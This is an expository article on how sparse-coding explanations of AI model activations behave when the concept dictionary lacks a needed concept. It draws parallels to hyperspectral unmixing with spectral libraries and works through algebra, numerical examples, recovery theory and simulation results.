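# When a concept dictionary lacks the concept a model uses: evidence from sparse coding, remote sensing and AI interpretability

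## Explaining a signal with a fixed list of components

A concept dictionary is a fixed list of concepts, each represented by a row of numbers, that researchers use to explain what happens inside an AI model. The model also turns each input into a row of numbers, called an activation, which people cannot read directly. An explanation method looks for a few dictionary entries whose weighted sum is close to the activation. Remote sensing has used the same approach for decades to identify minerals, soils and plants, by fitting the light from a patch of ground to a library of known spectra. Both methods can return only what the dictionary or library contains, and they usually return something even when the right entry is absent.

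*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) explained the activations of CLIP, a model that turns pictures and text into comparable vectors, with a dictionary of 15,000 common one- and two-word phrases. The dictionary almost certainly had no entry for "curly-coated retriever", and SpLiCE described photographs of the breed as "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". The authors say these phrases "perfectly describe" the main characteristics of the breed, which are those of a black retriever with poodle-textured fur.

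The list seems fair as a caption, since someone who had never seen the breed could probably pick it out from those three phrases. But there is no poodle in the photographs, so anyone who used such lists to count the animals in an image collection would count too many poodles. The list also doesn't show how CLIP recognises the breed. It would be the same whether CLIP composes the breed out of poodle-like and retriever-like parts or has a separate direction for it, which the three phrases paraphrase as closely as the dictionary allows.

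### Atoms, weights and the residual

A vector is an ordered list of numbers. A camera that measures how much light a surface reflects in three colour bands produces a vector of three numbers for each pixel. *Image Processing and Machine Learning for Hyperspectral Unmixing* (Rasti, Zouaoui and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a pixel that covers 20% water, 50% soil and 30% tree. To use invented numbers, water's reflectances might be (0.10, 0.05, 0.00), soil's (0.20, 0.30, 0.40) and tree's (0.10, 0.10, 0.50). Multiplying each vector by its material's share of the pixel and adding the results gives the pixel's vector, (0.15, 0.19, 0.35).

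Unmixing reverses this calculation, working out the shares from the pixel and the three known spectra. In this example, only one set of shares fits. With far more candidate spectra than colour bands, many combinations may reproduce the same pixel, so the method needs a rule for choosing among them. The usual rule is to prefer combinations of few spectra.

Some notation makes this exact. Call the signal x. Each vector in the dictionary is an *atom*, and the atoms d₁, d₂, …, dₙ form the columns of a matrix D. Each atom receives a weight, or *coefficient*, wᵢ. The reconstruction Dw is the sum of all the atoms multiplied by their weights, and the *residual* r = x − Dw is whatever the reconstruction leaves over. Sparse coding then chooses the weights that

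minimise ‖x − Dw‖² + λ(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ), with every wᵢ ≥ 0.

The first term is the squared distance between the signal and its reconstruction, which is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. The second term adds a penalty of λ for each unit of weight. Raising wᵢ slightly from zero reduces the first term at the rate 2dᵢ·r, where dᵢ·r measures the overlap between the atom and the current residual, and raises the second at the rate λ. So an atom enters the list only if its overlap with the residual exceeds λ/2. The procedure tests only this overlap, not whether the atom's concept is present. Because of the penalty, the residual does not vanish even with a complete dictionary, since at the solution every selected atom still overlaps with it by exactly λ/2.

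The goal is to use few atoms, but searching over all subsets is impractical, so the standard substitute is to keep the sum of the weights small. Bhalla and colleagues favor sparsity partly because earlier work found that people understand explanations best when they contain fewer than 32 concepts. They rule out negative weights because most concepts have no opposite. A negative weight on "day" could mean "night", but it is hard to say what a negative weight on "tiger" would mean. Remote sensing also rules out negative weights, because a material cannot cover a negative area.

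### Mixed pixels and spectral libraries

A hyperspectral camera records the light from each patch of ground, or pixel, in hundreds or thousands of narrow wavelength bands. A patch is often large enough to contain several materials, and their light adds up at the detector. Bioucas-Dias, Plaza and colleagues (2012), in *Hyperspectral Unmixing Overview*, describe this with the *linear mixing model*. In this model, a pixel's spectrum is the sum of the spectra of the pure materials, called *endmembers*, each weighted by the fraction of the area it covers, plus an error term for noise and modelling mistakes. The fractions, called *abundances*, cannot be negative and must sum to one.

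The model holds when materials lie side by side, like the squares of a checkerboard, and each ray of light hits only one of them. It fails when light bounces from one object to another before reaching the camera, because that light adds a product of the two objects' reflectances to the signal. It also fails for an intimate mixture, such as a fine blend of two minerals, because the mixture's reflectance is not a weighted average of its components' reflectances.

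Unmixing with a spectral library uses the objective above, with the library as D. A spectral library is a collection of spectra measured in advance, typically in a laboratory. The U.S. Geological Survey's library covers more than 1,300 materials, according to *Semiblind Hyperspectral Unmixing in the Presence of Spectral Library Mismatches* (2015). Ideally, every material absent from the scene gets a weight of zero.

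If abundances must sum to one, the sparsity penalty (λ times their sum) is the same for every answer, so it cannot favour sparse ones. *MiSiSUn* (2026) notes that most methods with this penalty therefore drop the rule. Incomplete dictionaries give another reason to doubt it. Bioucas-Dias and colleagues observe that researchers may expect the fractions to total less than one, because an algorithm may be unable to account for every material in a pixel. They leave open whether to relax the rule or treat the shortfall as modelling error.

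It is also not always obvious what belongs in the library, because whether a component counts as missing depends partly on the purpose. Their example is a brick pavement with mortar in the joints and two species of plant in the cracks. Someone mapping pavements needs one endmember for "brick" and can ignore the mortar, while someone looking for an invasive weed needs separate endmembers for the two plants. Similarly, a single "retriever dog" atom is enough unless someone needs to distinguish the breeds.

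### The same step applied to a model's activations

The same objective applies to a model's activations, with an activation replacing the spectrum and concept vectors replacing the library. *SCoCCA* (2026), a method for models of images and text, approximates activations as a concept dictionary multiplied by sparse weights, and explicitly assumes that the relation is linear. Methods differ more in where their concepts come from. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) classifies methods by whether the concepts take part in the model's prediction or serve only to analyse a trained model, and by whether people specify the concepts or an algorithm discovers them.

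*Dictionaries written by people* start with concept names, and researchers then find a vector for each name. Bhalla and colleagues got their vectors by feeding phrases to CLIP's text encoder. For a model without a text encoder, researchers can collect examples with and without a concept and fit a direction that separates the two groups. With either method, the name is certain, but it is much less certain that the vector matches anything the model uses.

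*Dictionaries learned from activations* have the opposite problem, in that their atoms come without names. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the main tool, a small network called a sparse autoencoder. Its encoder computes a sparse set of weights from an activation, and its decoder multiplies them by its atoms to rebuild the activation. Training adjusts both parts over a large body of text. Each learned unit, or *latent*, has its own atom, and people or automated tools name it afterwards by looking at the inputs on which it responds most strongly. Once training ends, this dictionary is as fixed as a written one. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting point often share fewer than half their latents, which is a reason to doubt that the dictionary is complete.

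*Concepts built into the model* remove the translation step. A concept bottleneck model predicts scores for a set of named concepts and derives its answer from those scores alone. The basic version reconstructs nothing, so it has no residual where a missing concept could show up. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, a language model that does have a residual. Its last internal state is the sum of contributions from more than 33,000 named concepts, contributions from a larger set of unnamed concepts, and an explicit residual. Each output score therefore splits exactly into the same three parts. The unnamed set follows earlier work that added one because a fixed list of supervised concepts cannot capture everything in the input.

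### How far the two fields correspond

| Remote sensing | Explanation of AI models |
|---|---|
| Spectrum of one pixel | Activation for one input |
| Spectral library | Concept dictionary |
| Library spectrum of a material | Atom for a concept |
| Abundance | Coefficient |
| Blind unmixing, which estimates the endmembers from the image | Training a sparse autoencoder |
| Material without a library spectrum | Concept without an atom |

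Published work already draws this correspondence for learned dictionaries. *EndNet* (2017) unmixes hyperspectral images with a sparse autoencoder. *Deep Learning for EELS hyperspectral images unmixing* (2023) applies the idea to spectra from electron microscopes, and treats the decoder's weights as endmembers and the encoder's outputs as abundances. For fixed libraries, the comparison is an inference from the shared equation. It supports conclusions about what the fitting procedure will do with a given signal and dictionary, but it does not show that concepts behave like minerals.

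A model's activations may not be simple sums of concepts. Light mixes by known physics, and Bioucas-Dias and colleagues mention laboratory experiments confirming that the weights in a linear mixture match the relative area each material covers. No comparable law covers activations. Barez and colleagues review the hypothesis that models represent concepts as directions that add up, and conclude that it is a useful approximation in some settings. Their counterexamples include concepts spread over several interacting subspaces. Madsen and colleagues build additivity into their architecture because an ordinary model may not have it.

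A geologist who doubts a mineral map can collect a rock from the site, but there is no comparable way to inspect the concept a model was using. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) reflects this limit by defining a "feature" as a true but unknown property and a latent as what the autoencoder learned. Experiments on the model help only partly. Barez and colleagues give the example of a direction that makes a language model refuse requests or comply with them. Finding it does not establish that the model represents refusal only in that way. Even crude checks are weaker, because no value in a concept vector is physically impossible. In remote sensing, by contrast, *EndNet* shows a conventional autoencoder producing endmembers with negative reflectance, which anyone can reject.

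Kůr and colleagues prove that an accurate reconstruction limits the change in the model's output. If the root-mean-square reconstruction error is E, and the rest of the model can magnify a change in the activation by at most a factor of L, then running the model on the reconstruction changes its output by at most L × E, also measured as a root mean square. The concept weights must then carry enough information to recover the output to within that error. But the proof does not use the concepts' names, so a small bound does not show that the names are correct. If "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog" rebuilt the activation perfectly, the bound would be zero even though no poodle was present.

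### Three failures

**A missing component** is a material or concept that contributes to the signal but has no atom. Real libraries normally have missing components, and *MiSiSUn* states that even a carefully pruned library cannot represent every endmember in a real scene. The unexplained part of the signal either stays in the residual or is assigned to atoms that overlap with it. A *spurious selection* occurs when an atom receives weight even though its concept is absent from the signal.

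**A library mismatch** occurs when the library has an atom for a material or concept, but that material or concept looks different in the data. Rasti and colleagues list the usual causes: soil changes its spectrum with moisture, leaves change with the season, and slopes and shadows alter the light. *Spectral Variability Augmented Sparse Unmixing of Hyperspectral Images* (2021) warns that errors in an endmember spectrum carry over into the abundances. One remedy, which *Spectral Variability in Hyperspectral Data Unmixing* (2020) reviews, is to store several spectra for each material. This makes the search much larger, since ten materials with five spectra each already allow almost ten million sets of endmembers. CLIP also has a mismatch because its text and image vectors occupy different regions, and Bhalla and colleagues had to correct for this before they could use words to describe images.

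**Confusion between similar atoms** can happen even when the right atom is present and accurate. A dictionary's *coherence* is the largest similarity between any two of its atoms, usually measured as the cosine of the angle between them. When two atoms point in almost the same direction, a little noise can move weight from one to the other. The 2015 work on library mismatches reports very high coherence in spectral libraries, and Barez and colleagues think it is probably unavoidable in the activations of large language models. When coherence is high, quite different sparse combinations can produce the same signal, so even a perfect fit may not identify the right one. A related fault occurs in sparse autoencoders, where a latent for "starts with S" may not activate on the word "short" because a latent specific to "short" has absorbed part of its direction and activates instead.

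New atoms can cover missing materials and seasonal variants, but many of them will be close to atoms already in the dictionary, which makes confusion more likely. It is also rarely possible to tell from the output which failure has occurred. "Poodle" could have appeared because the breed had no atom, because its atom fitted the photographs badly, or because a similar atom was given the weight instead. In CLIP's case, a missing atom is the most likely explanation, because accuracy on ImageNet, the photograph collection that includes the breed, rose once Bhalla and colleagues added ImageNet's class names to the dictionary. That improvement was measured across the whole collection, so it is only indirect evidence about one dog.

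## What the algebra predicts when a component is missing or varies

Once a method has selected its atoms, fairly simple algebra shows where a missing component goes. Suppose every component of a signal has an atom except one. Write m for the vector of the missing component, with length one, and a for its strength. The signal is then

x = Dw + a·m + noise,

where w holds the true weights of the components that do have atoms. Leave the sparsity penalty aside for the moment, and suppose that the selected set S contains every true atom and perhaps a few wrong ones. *Least squares* gives those atoms the weights that make the squared length of the residual as small as possible.

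### False weight and residual

Let D_S be the matrix of selected atoms, none of which is a weighted sum of the others. At the best weights, the residual has no overlap with any selected atom, because otherwise a small change in that atom's weight would shorten it further. In symbols, D_Sᵀ(x − D_Sŵ) = 0, where ŵ stands for the fitted weights and the superscript T turns columns into rows. Solving for ŵ and inserting the formula for x gives

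ŵ = w_S + a(D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹D_Sᵀm + noise,

r = a(I − P_S)m + noise.

Here w_S contains the correct weights, with a zero for each wrong atom. D_Sᵀm lists the overlaps between m and the selected atoms, and (D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹ corrects for overlaps among those atoms, so that a feature two atoms share isn't counted twice. Their product, (D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹D_Sᵀm, gives the weights that best approximate m. The fit adds these weights, scaled by the missing component's strength, to the correct ones. The matrix P_S = D_S(D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹D_Sᵀ replaces a vector with the closest weighted sum of the selected atoms, and I leaves a vector unchanged, so (I − P_S)m is the part of m that the selected atoms cannot reproduce. Only this part of m remains in the residual.

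The false weight has the same formula as the error in a regression that leaves out a relevant variable, which econometricians call *omitted-variable bias*. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) derives this error as the product of the omitted variable's own coefficient (here a) and the coefficients from regressing the omitted variable on the included ones (here the imitation weights). *Spectral Deconfounding via Perturbed Sparse Linear Models* (2018) describes the same problem in sparse models with many candidate variables, where hidden variables that correlate with the candidates add spurious correlations. Averaging over many pixels or inputs reduces the noise but does not remove this bias if the missing component keeps appearing.

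If CLIP has a separate direction for the curly-coated retriever, the weights on "poodle" and "retriever dog" would be false weights of this kind. This inference from the formula assumes that CLIP's activations are sums.

### A worked example

Take a camera with three colour bands and a library of two materials, soil with the spectrum (1, 0, 0) and grass with (0, 1, 0). The ground also has moss on it, with the spectrum (0, 0.8, 0.6), which the library lacks. These numbers are invented, and much tidier than real spectra. A pixel of 0.6 soil and 0.4 moss, with no grass and no noise, has the spectrum

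x = 0.6·(1, 0, 0) + 0.4·(0, 0.8, 0.6) = (0.60, 0.32, 0.24).

The two library spectra are perpendicular and have length one, so each least-squares weight is the dot product of that spectrum with the pixel. Soil gets the correct weight, 0.60, but grass gets 0.32 even though the pixel contains none. The residual is (0, 0, 0.24).

The reconstruction fits well by the usual measure, *cosine similarity*, which is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and equals one when they point the same way. The cosine similarity between the reconstruction (0.60, 0.32, 0) and the pixel is 0.943. But the list omits moss, which supplies 31% of the pixel's squared length, and assigns about a third of the total weight to grass, which isn't in the pixel. The grass atom has absorbed 64% of the moss's squared length, so the residual contains only the other 36%.

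If the moss instead has the spectrum (0.6, 0.8, 0), the pixel becomes (0.84, 0.32, 0). The fit gives soil 0.84 and grass 0.32, with no residual and a cosine similarity of one. The error can't be detected from the output, because a pixel containing 0.84 soil and 0.32 grass would have the same spectrum.

### When a missing component is visible

These two cases differ in the angle θ between m and the *span* of the selected atoms, which is the set of all their weighted sums. In the example, the span is the plane that contains soil and grass. The missing component leaves a residual of length a·sin θ, so it is invisible when it lies in the span, however strong it is. Otherwise it is visible in principle, but in a single noisy pixel a·sin θ also has to stand out from the part of the noise that falls outside the span. Practical residual tests pool many pixels partly for this reason.

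If a missing component m had a random direction, it would nearly always be visible. On average, k atoms chosen without regard to m capture a fraction k/d of its squared length in a space of d dimensions, which is about 2% for five materials and 224 wavelength bands. Real missing components can be less visible because they resemble other components, as moss resembles other plants and a dog resembles other dogs, and because a sparse method tends to choose the atoms that best absorb them.

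Requiring non-negative weights can reveal a missing component that unrestricted least squares would fit without a residual. Activations, unlike spectra, can have negative entries. For example, 0.6 of the atom (1, 0, 0) plus 0.4 of a missing concept (0.8, −0.6, 0) gives the signal (0.92, −0.24, 0). Unrestricted least squares fits this exactly by giving the atom (0, 1, 0) a weight of −0.24. A non-negative fit has to set that weight to zero, which leaves a residual of 0.24. The residual appears only when the concept represented by (0, 1, 0) is absent or weak. If the signal also contained 0.4 of that concept, the fit would lower its weight to 0.16 and leave no residual, so the missing component would go undetected.

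### A concept whose form varies

The same algebra applies when a material's spectrum differs from its library entry. Suppose a pixel contains half a unit of soil, but the soil is damp and its spectrum is (0.8, 0.6, 0) instead of the library's (1, 0, 0). The pixel is (0.40, 0.30, 0), and the fit gives 0.40 to soil and 0.30 to grass, again with no residual. The soil weight is a fifth too low, and grass gets three quarters as much weight as soil even though the pixel contains no grass.

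To apply the formula, we can write the true spectrum as the library spectrum plus an error, e = (−0.2, 0.6, 0). The pixel is then half a unit of library soil plus half a unit of e, which has no atom and so behaves as a missing component. Unlike the moss's strength, the strength of e rises and falls with the soil's. Herman and Strohmer (2009), in *General Deviants*, call this *multiplicative noise* and note that it is harder to analyse than ordinary noise because it correlates with the signal of interest.

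In the example, the ratio of grass to soil is 3 to 4 in every pixel of damp soil, however much damp soil the pixel contains. Someone who looked at thousands of such pixels would always find the two materials together, and might well mistake this for a fact about where grass grows. A concept that a model represents a little differently from its atom could produce the same pattern. If the soil's form also varies from pixel to pixel, the ratio varies too. *Spectral Variability in Hyperspectral Data Unmixing* lists wrong abundances and the selection of too many endmembers as the consequences in remote sensing, and the algebra predicts both.

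### What constraints and penalties change

Unmixing and concept methods rarely use plain least squares. The table below shows how common restrictions change the estimate for the first moss pixel, (0.60, 0.32, 0.24), whose true content is 0.60 soil, no grass and 0.40 moss. Here γ is half the penalty λ from the earlier objective, and it is the overlap an atom needs to enter the list.

| Method | Soil | Grass | Length of residual |
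|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.240 |
| Weights must sum to one | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.247 |
| Penalty with γ = 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.250 |
| Penalty with γ = 0.32 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.512 |
| Penalty with γ = 0.32, then refitting | 0.60 | 0 | 0.400 |

The sum-to-one rule makes the error worse here. The least-squares weights add up to 0.92, and the rule spreads the remaining 0.08 equally over the two atoms. This also removes the shortfall, which could have been a sign of a missing material, though a poor one. The total fell short by only 0.08 when the missing share was 0.40, and with the other moss, (0.6, 0.8, 0), the total is 1.16. The rule helps with that other moss because it lowers the weights to 0.76 and 0.24, which creates a residual of 0.11 where there was none. In real scenes, however, a change in brightness could just as easily produce such a residual. Bioucas-Dias and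 colleagues observe that the rule rarely holds in practice, and that penalised fits without it often unmix better.

The penalty shrinks the weights. When the atoms are perpendicular and have length one, minimising the squared residual plus 2γ times the sum of the weights lowers each weight by γ, or sets it to zero if it would become negative. In the general formula from *Just Relax* (Tropp, 2006), the selected weights fall by γ(D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹1 if they are all positive, where 1 is a column of ones. For two atoms with a cosine of 0.8, each weight falls by only about 0.56γ, because lowering one weight leaves more for the other atom to fit.

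Adding the moss spectrum makes the library complete. With γ still at 0.05, the fit selects soil and moss, with weights of 0.55 and 0.35, and correctly gives grass no weight. But the penalty makes both weights 0.05 too low, which leaves a residual of length 0.07. A residual from a penalised fit therefore does not, on its own, show that the dictionary is incomplete.

*Refitting* removes the shrinkage by running least squares again on the selected atoms, without the penalty. Herman and Strohmer note that this improves accuracy in theory and in simulation, although they did not pursue it. With the complete library, refitting gives exactly 0.60 soil and 0.40 moss, with no residual. With the incomplete library and the same small penalty, it gives the least-squares answer in the top row of the table. The residual of 0.24 is then due to the moss alone, which makes it easier to interpret. However,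 refitting also restores the false grass weight in full.

**A larger penalty** can delete the false atom. At γ = 0.32 grass drops out, and after refitting, soil has its correct weight and the residual contains all of the moss, with length 0.40. That would be ideal, but the same penalty also deletes any true material on a perpendicular atom with a weight below 0.32, and its light would then look like another missing component in the residual. If the moss had a strength of 1 instead of 0.4, the false grass weight would be 0.8, and any penalty large enough to delete grass would delete soil first.

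### Large dictionaries and similar atoms

A larger dictionary that still lacks the right material can fit a pixel better while adding false materials. Suppose the library gains a third material, sand, with the spectrum (0, 0, 1), but still has no moss. The first moss pixel now fits with zero residual as 0.60 soil, 0.32 grass and 0.24 sand, but the fit includes two false materials instead of one.

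If negative weights are allowed, d atoms can reproduce every signal in a d-dimensional space as long as no atom is a weighted sum of the others. Bioucas-Dias and colleagues use a library of 342 spectra with 224 bands each, so it has more than enough atoms. Only restrictions on the weights stop such a dictionary from fitting almost any signal. Tropp notes that when the penalty is close to zero, the solution for nearly every signal uses at least d atoms, which explains little about the signal.

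Sparsity helps most when the right atom is available. If the library contains both moss and sand, two combinations fit the pixel exactly. The weights total 1.00 for soil and moss, and 1.16 for soil, grass and sand, so the penalty favours soil and moss, the true description. Without the moss atom, only the false description fits exactly. A small penalty keeps it with slightly lower weights, and a larger one removes sand and then grass.

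Coherence makes selection even harder, because noise can decide which of two similar atoms enters. If both enter, the correction (D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹ becomes large, because the division of weight between them depends on the small difference between the atoms. A missing component that resembles one slightly more than the other can then distort both weights.

In another invented case, suppose two atoms have a cosine of 0.95, and a missing component has overlaps of 0.8 and 0.7 with them. At strength 0.4, the missing component raises the weight of the closer atom by 0.55 and lowers the other by 0.25. If both concepts were present with a true weight of 0.30 each, the fitted weights would be 0.85 and 0.05, and a reader would conclude that one concept dominates and the other hardly matters. The increase of 0.55 is also larger than the missing component's own strength of 0.4, which cannot happen when the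 atoms are perpendicular.

### When sparse coding finds the right atoms

Mathematicians have worked out conditions that guarantee a sparse method will recover the true atoms. The most basic condition is that in every group of 2K atoms, none is a weighted sum of the others. If it holds, a noiseless signal that combines K atoms cannot be produced by any other list of K or fewer atoms. Bajwa and Pezeshki explain in *Finite Frames for Sparse Signal Processing* that this condition is necessary and sufficient for the guarantee to cover every signal made from K atoms. Checking it directly would mean examining every group of 2K atoms, which is impossible for a large dictionary.

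Coherence, written μ, is easy to compute and gives a stricter condition that is sufficient but not necessary:

K < ½(1 + 1/μ).

If this holds and there is no noise, three procedures all recover the true atoms and weights. An exhaustive search finds the shortest exact list. *Basis pursuit* finds the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights. At each step, *orthogonal matching pursuit* adds the atom that overlaps most with the residual and then refits all the weights.

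The condition allows only five atoms at a coherence of 0.1, and only one at 0.5. The coherence of n atoms in d dimensions cannot be smaller than √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))), a limit known as the Welch bound. For 15,000 atoms in 512 dimensions this limit is 0.043, so even the best possible dictionary of that size would have a guarantee for at most 12 concepts. A dictionary that contains both "poodle" and "retriever dog" is surely much more coherent than that. In the library that Bioucas-Dias and colleagues use, the closest spectra may be only about 3 degrees apart, which corresponds to a coherence of almost 0.999. The condition then covers only pixels with a single material.

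These figures describe the worst case, and sparse methods often do much better. Bajwa and Pezeshki also show that for typical signals, K can grow roughly with 1/μ² instead of 1/μ if the atoms are well spread out. But their results for typical signals assume that every combination of atoms is equally likely, and the basis pursuit results also assume random signs. Concepts and materials occur in characteristic combinations, and their weights are never negative, so it is unclear how well these results apply to them.

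Requiring non-negative weights can make a solution unique even without a penalty. Bioucas-Dias and colleagues cite a result that, for dictionaries like spectral libraries, an exact solution with non-negative weights is the only such solution if it is sparse enough. The result requires all the atoms to lie on one side of some plane through the origin. Spectra do, because light cannot be negative, but concept vectors might not, especially after a researcher subtracts their average.

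### How much interference the guarantees allow

With noise, recovery depends on how much the extra part of the signal overlaps with the atoms. Tropp's main result uses the *exact recovery coefficient*, which measures how distinct the true atoms are from the rest. Each atom outside the true set has a set of weights that best rebuilds it from the true atoms. The coefficient is one minus the largest sum of absolute weights for any of these outside atoms. Fitting the signal with the true atoms alone leaves a remainder. If the remainder's overlap with every atom is at most γ times the coefficient, the penalised fit selects no wrong atoms and keeps every true atom whose least-squares weight exceeds a certain multiple of γ. *Corrigendum in "Just Relax"* (Tropp, 2009) closed a gap in the proof.

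For the moss pixel, the condition gives the same threshold as before. Soil is the only true atom in the library, and grass is perpendicular to it, so the coefficient is 1. Fitting soil leaves the whole moss contribution in the residual, which overlaps with grass by 0.32. A penalty with γ of at least 0.32 therefore keeps grass out of the fit.

Tropp's examples also show that the direction of the interference can matter more than its size. If K·μ is at most one third and every true weight is 1 or −1, the penalised fit identifies the atoms and signs correctly whenever the noise vector is shorter than about 0.237. A missing component as strong as the listed ones has length 1, more than four times that limit. Tropp's next example uses random noise and a signal made of five atoms, from a dictionary of 32,768 atoms in 256 dimensions with a coherence of 1/16. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation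 of 0.05 in each entry typically has a length of 0.8, yet the fit still recovers the five atoms with a probability above 95%. Random noise barely overlaps with any particular atom, so it rarely causes the fit to select a wrong one.

The same condition shows when a missing concept would be equally harmless. With the penalty from that example, γ = 0.53, and no other noise, a missing concept of strength 1 brings in no false atoms if its overlap with each outside atom stays below about 0.31. This overlap counts only the part of the concept that the five true atoms cannot reproduce; the part they can reproduce still distorts their weights. An isolated concept might pass this test, but a dog breed probably would not if the dictionary contains many other dog concepts. The theory therefore gives the most protection against missing concepts that resemble nothing in the dictionary, which are also the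 easiest to see in the residual.

### Results on mismatched dictionaries

Herman and Strohmer extended the theory to dictionaries whose atoms are all slightly wrong. They proved that, under suitable conditions, the error in the weights grows at most in proportion to the relative error in the dictionary. In simulations, they drew random dictionaries of 512 atoms in 128 dimensions, added random errors and ran basis pursuit 100 times for each setting. For signals made from ten atoms, dictionary errors of 1%, 5% and 10% led to average errors in the weights of 0.97%, 4.9% and 9.7%.

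This is reassuring for small mismatches, but the simulation is a favourable case because random atoms are seldom close to one another and a random error rarely points towards another atom. When damp soil looks partly like grass, by contrast, all of the mismatch goes into the wrong weights. The worst-case bound is also much looser than the simulation. For a dictionary that nearly preserves the lengths of sparse signals and has an error of 5%, the weights could be wrong by up to about half the length of the signal. The theorem no longer applies once the relative error reaches about 19%, which for a single atom is a turn of roughly 11 degrees, and the damp soil in the example is 37 degrees away from the library's version.

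Mismatch can be large even when the true components are simple. A standard way to analyse a sound or a radar echo is to describe it with a grid of pure frequencies, called a discrete Fourier transform (DFT) basis. Chi, Pezeshki and colleagues (2010) argue in *Sensitivity to basis mismatch in compressed sensing* that no physical field is really sparse in such a basis, or in any basis known in advance, however fine the grid. For example, if a pure tone lies exactly halfway between two grid frequencies, each of them receives about 41% of its energy, and the remaining 19% spreads over all the others. The analysis then represents one tone as many frequencies, none of which is in the sound. Together these frequencies fit the sound perfectly, so the residual is zero and can't be used to detect the mistake.

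A finer grid reduces the mismatch but raises coherence. Atoms at the original grid frequencies are perpendicular to one another. Doubling the number of frequencies gives neighbouring atoms a cosine of about 0.64, and the coherence condition then guarantees recovery of only a single tone. If a concept dictionary were expanded to include an atom for every variant of a concept, the rate at which coherence rose would depend on how the model represents those variants.

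All these results assume that the signal is a sparse combination of dictionary atoms plus some limited interference, and a missing atom breaks that assumption. The model can only count the missing component as interference, but that component may be as strong as the listed ones and overlap heavily with particular atoms. Mismatch theory relaxes the assumption only slightly, since it allows inaccurate atoms but still requires one for every true component. *Semiblind Hyperspectral Unmixing in the Presence of Spectral Library Mismatches* states this requirement for its own model, in which an algorithm corrects the dictionary during the fit but can move each atom only a limited distance. The moss spectrum is 37 degrees from the grass atom, so treating moss as a distorted form of grass falls well outside the range of Herman and Strohmer's theorem. If an algorithm did move the grass atom all the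 way to the moss spectrum, the weights would be right and the residual would vanish, but the map would still label the moss as grass.

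## Simulated mixtures: how often the wrong material is selected

The algebra shows how a fit can give weight to the wrong material, but not how often this happens with real spectra and realistic noise. Simulations can measure how often, because researchers mix known spectra in known shares and can check every answer. However, the remote-sensing simulations below all use libraries that contain every material in the mixtures, so they test whether a method confuses similar materials or copes with spectra that vary. The only tests here in which the library leaves out a component of the mixture come from genetics.

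### Desert plants at low cover

In *Linear Unmixing of Simulated, Noisy Spectra*, Okin and Roberts wanted to know why their attempts to map desert vegetation from aerial images had had limited success. They measured the spectra of three plants (dry *Schismus* grass, creosote bush and the saltbush *Atriplex polycarpa*) and three soils (blown sand, a gravel-covered delta deposit and the soil of an abandoned field) in the Mojave Desert. They also included green lawn grass to represent lush vegetation. They then mixed each plant spectrum with each soil spectrum at 26 levels of plant cover, from 0 to 50%, to produce 312 spectra.

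They then added random noise at the level reported in 1998 for AVIRIS, an airborne hyperspectral sensor whose signal is 300 to 1,200 times as strong as its noise in most bands. They made 16 noisy copies of the whole set and compared every noisy spectrum with all 312 noise-free ones. The library therefore consisted of ready-made mixtures and always included the exact mixture behind each noisy spectrum. They could darken a candidate to improve its fit, but hardly brighten it, and they selected the candidate with the smallest error.

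A filter rejected a match if the root-mean-square error exceeded 2.5%, or if the residual stayed on the same side of zero for more than seven bands in a row, which would suggest a systematic difference and not just noise. Every mistake that Okin and Roberts counted had passed both tests.

Even so, in the worst cases the method named the wrong plant more than half the time. Guessing at random among four plants would be wrong 75% of the time. The error rate depended heavily on the plant. The method misidentified lawn grass less than 10% of the time, and only where the grass covered less than 10% of the ground. For *A. polycarpa* the error rate was at least 15% at every level of cover. Lawn grass has a distinctive spectrum, with deep water absorption bands and a steep rise just beyond red light, while the two desert shrubs have much flatter spectra.

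Low cover makes plants harder to tell apart because the soil dilutes the difference between them. If two mixtures have the same soil and the same plant cover f, their spectra differ by only f times the difference between the two plants' spectra, so at 10% cover only a tenth of the contrast remains. Two or more candidates often fitted a noisy spectrum equally well.

Okin and Roberts repeated the test with a noisy library, comparing each noisy spectrum with all the others in its set. The exact mixture was no longer a candidate, but the same plant on the same soil, with cover two percentage points higher or lower, still was. Error rates rose. For all three desert plants they stayed above 30% where cover was below 20%, and for the two shrubs they stayed above 25% where cover was below 40%. The authors took 30% as a generous limit on acceptable error, which gave each plant a minimum cover:

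| Plant | Cover below which the method misidentified it too often |
|---|---|
| Green lawn grass | 10% |
| Dry *Schismus* grass | 20% |
| Creosote bush | 30% |
| *A. polycarpa* | 40% |

The method estimated the amount of vegetation more reliably than its type. Excluding *A. polycarpa*, the estimated cover was off by more than 10 percentage points in fewer than 10% of cases with the clean library and fewer than 30% with the noisy one. Overestimates were nearly twice as common as underestimates. These results come from a different kind of data, but by analogy, a coefficient in a concept explanation might be about the right size and still have the wrong label, particularly if it is small.

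Some errors arose because two materials together looked like a third. *A. polycarpa* growing on field soil resembles delta soil with less vegetation, but is darker. The method could darken a candidate but not brighten it, so it could match this mixture by darkening the delta soil. The fit was then good, but the soil was wrong and the vegetation was underestimated.

These results were a best case, because the library and the simulated scene differed only by sensor noise. Natural variation within a plant species is far larger. A desert plant's reflectance is 300 to 1,200 times the sensor noise, but only 2 to 14 times the typical variation within its species. Okin and Roberts concluded that the technique can't reliably identify vegetation or measure its cover where plants occupy less than about 30% of the ground. It did better with soils, which it misidentified less than 20% of the time in most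 cases with the clean library.

### Letting library spectra move within a limit

Xiao Fu and colleagues tested larger differences between library and scene in *Semiblind Hyperspectral Unmixing in the Presence of Spectral Library Mismatches*. They simulated 5,000-pixel images from 332 mineral and other spectra, then gave the unmixing methods a library with a random error in every spectrum. The largest error in each test ranged from about 1% to 18% of the length of the shortest spectrum.

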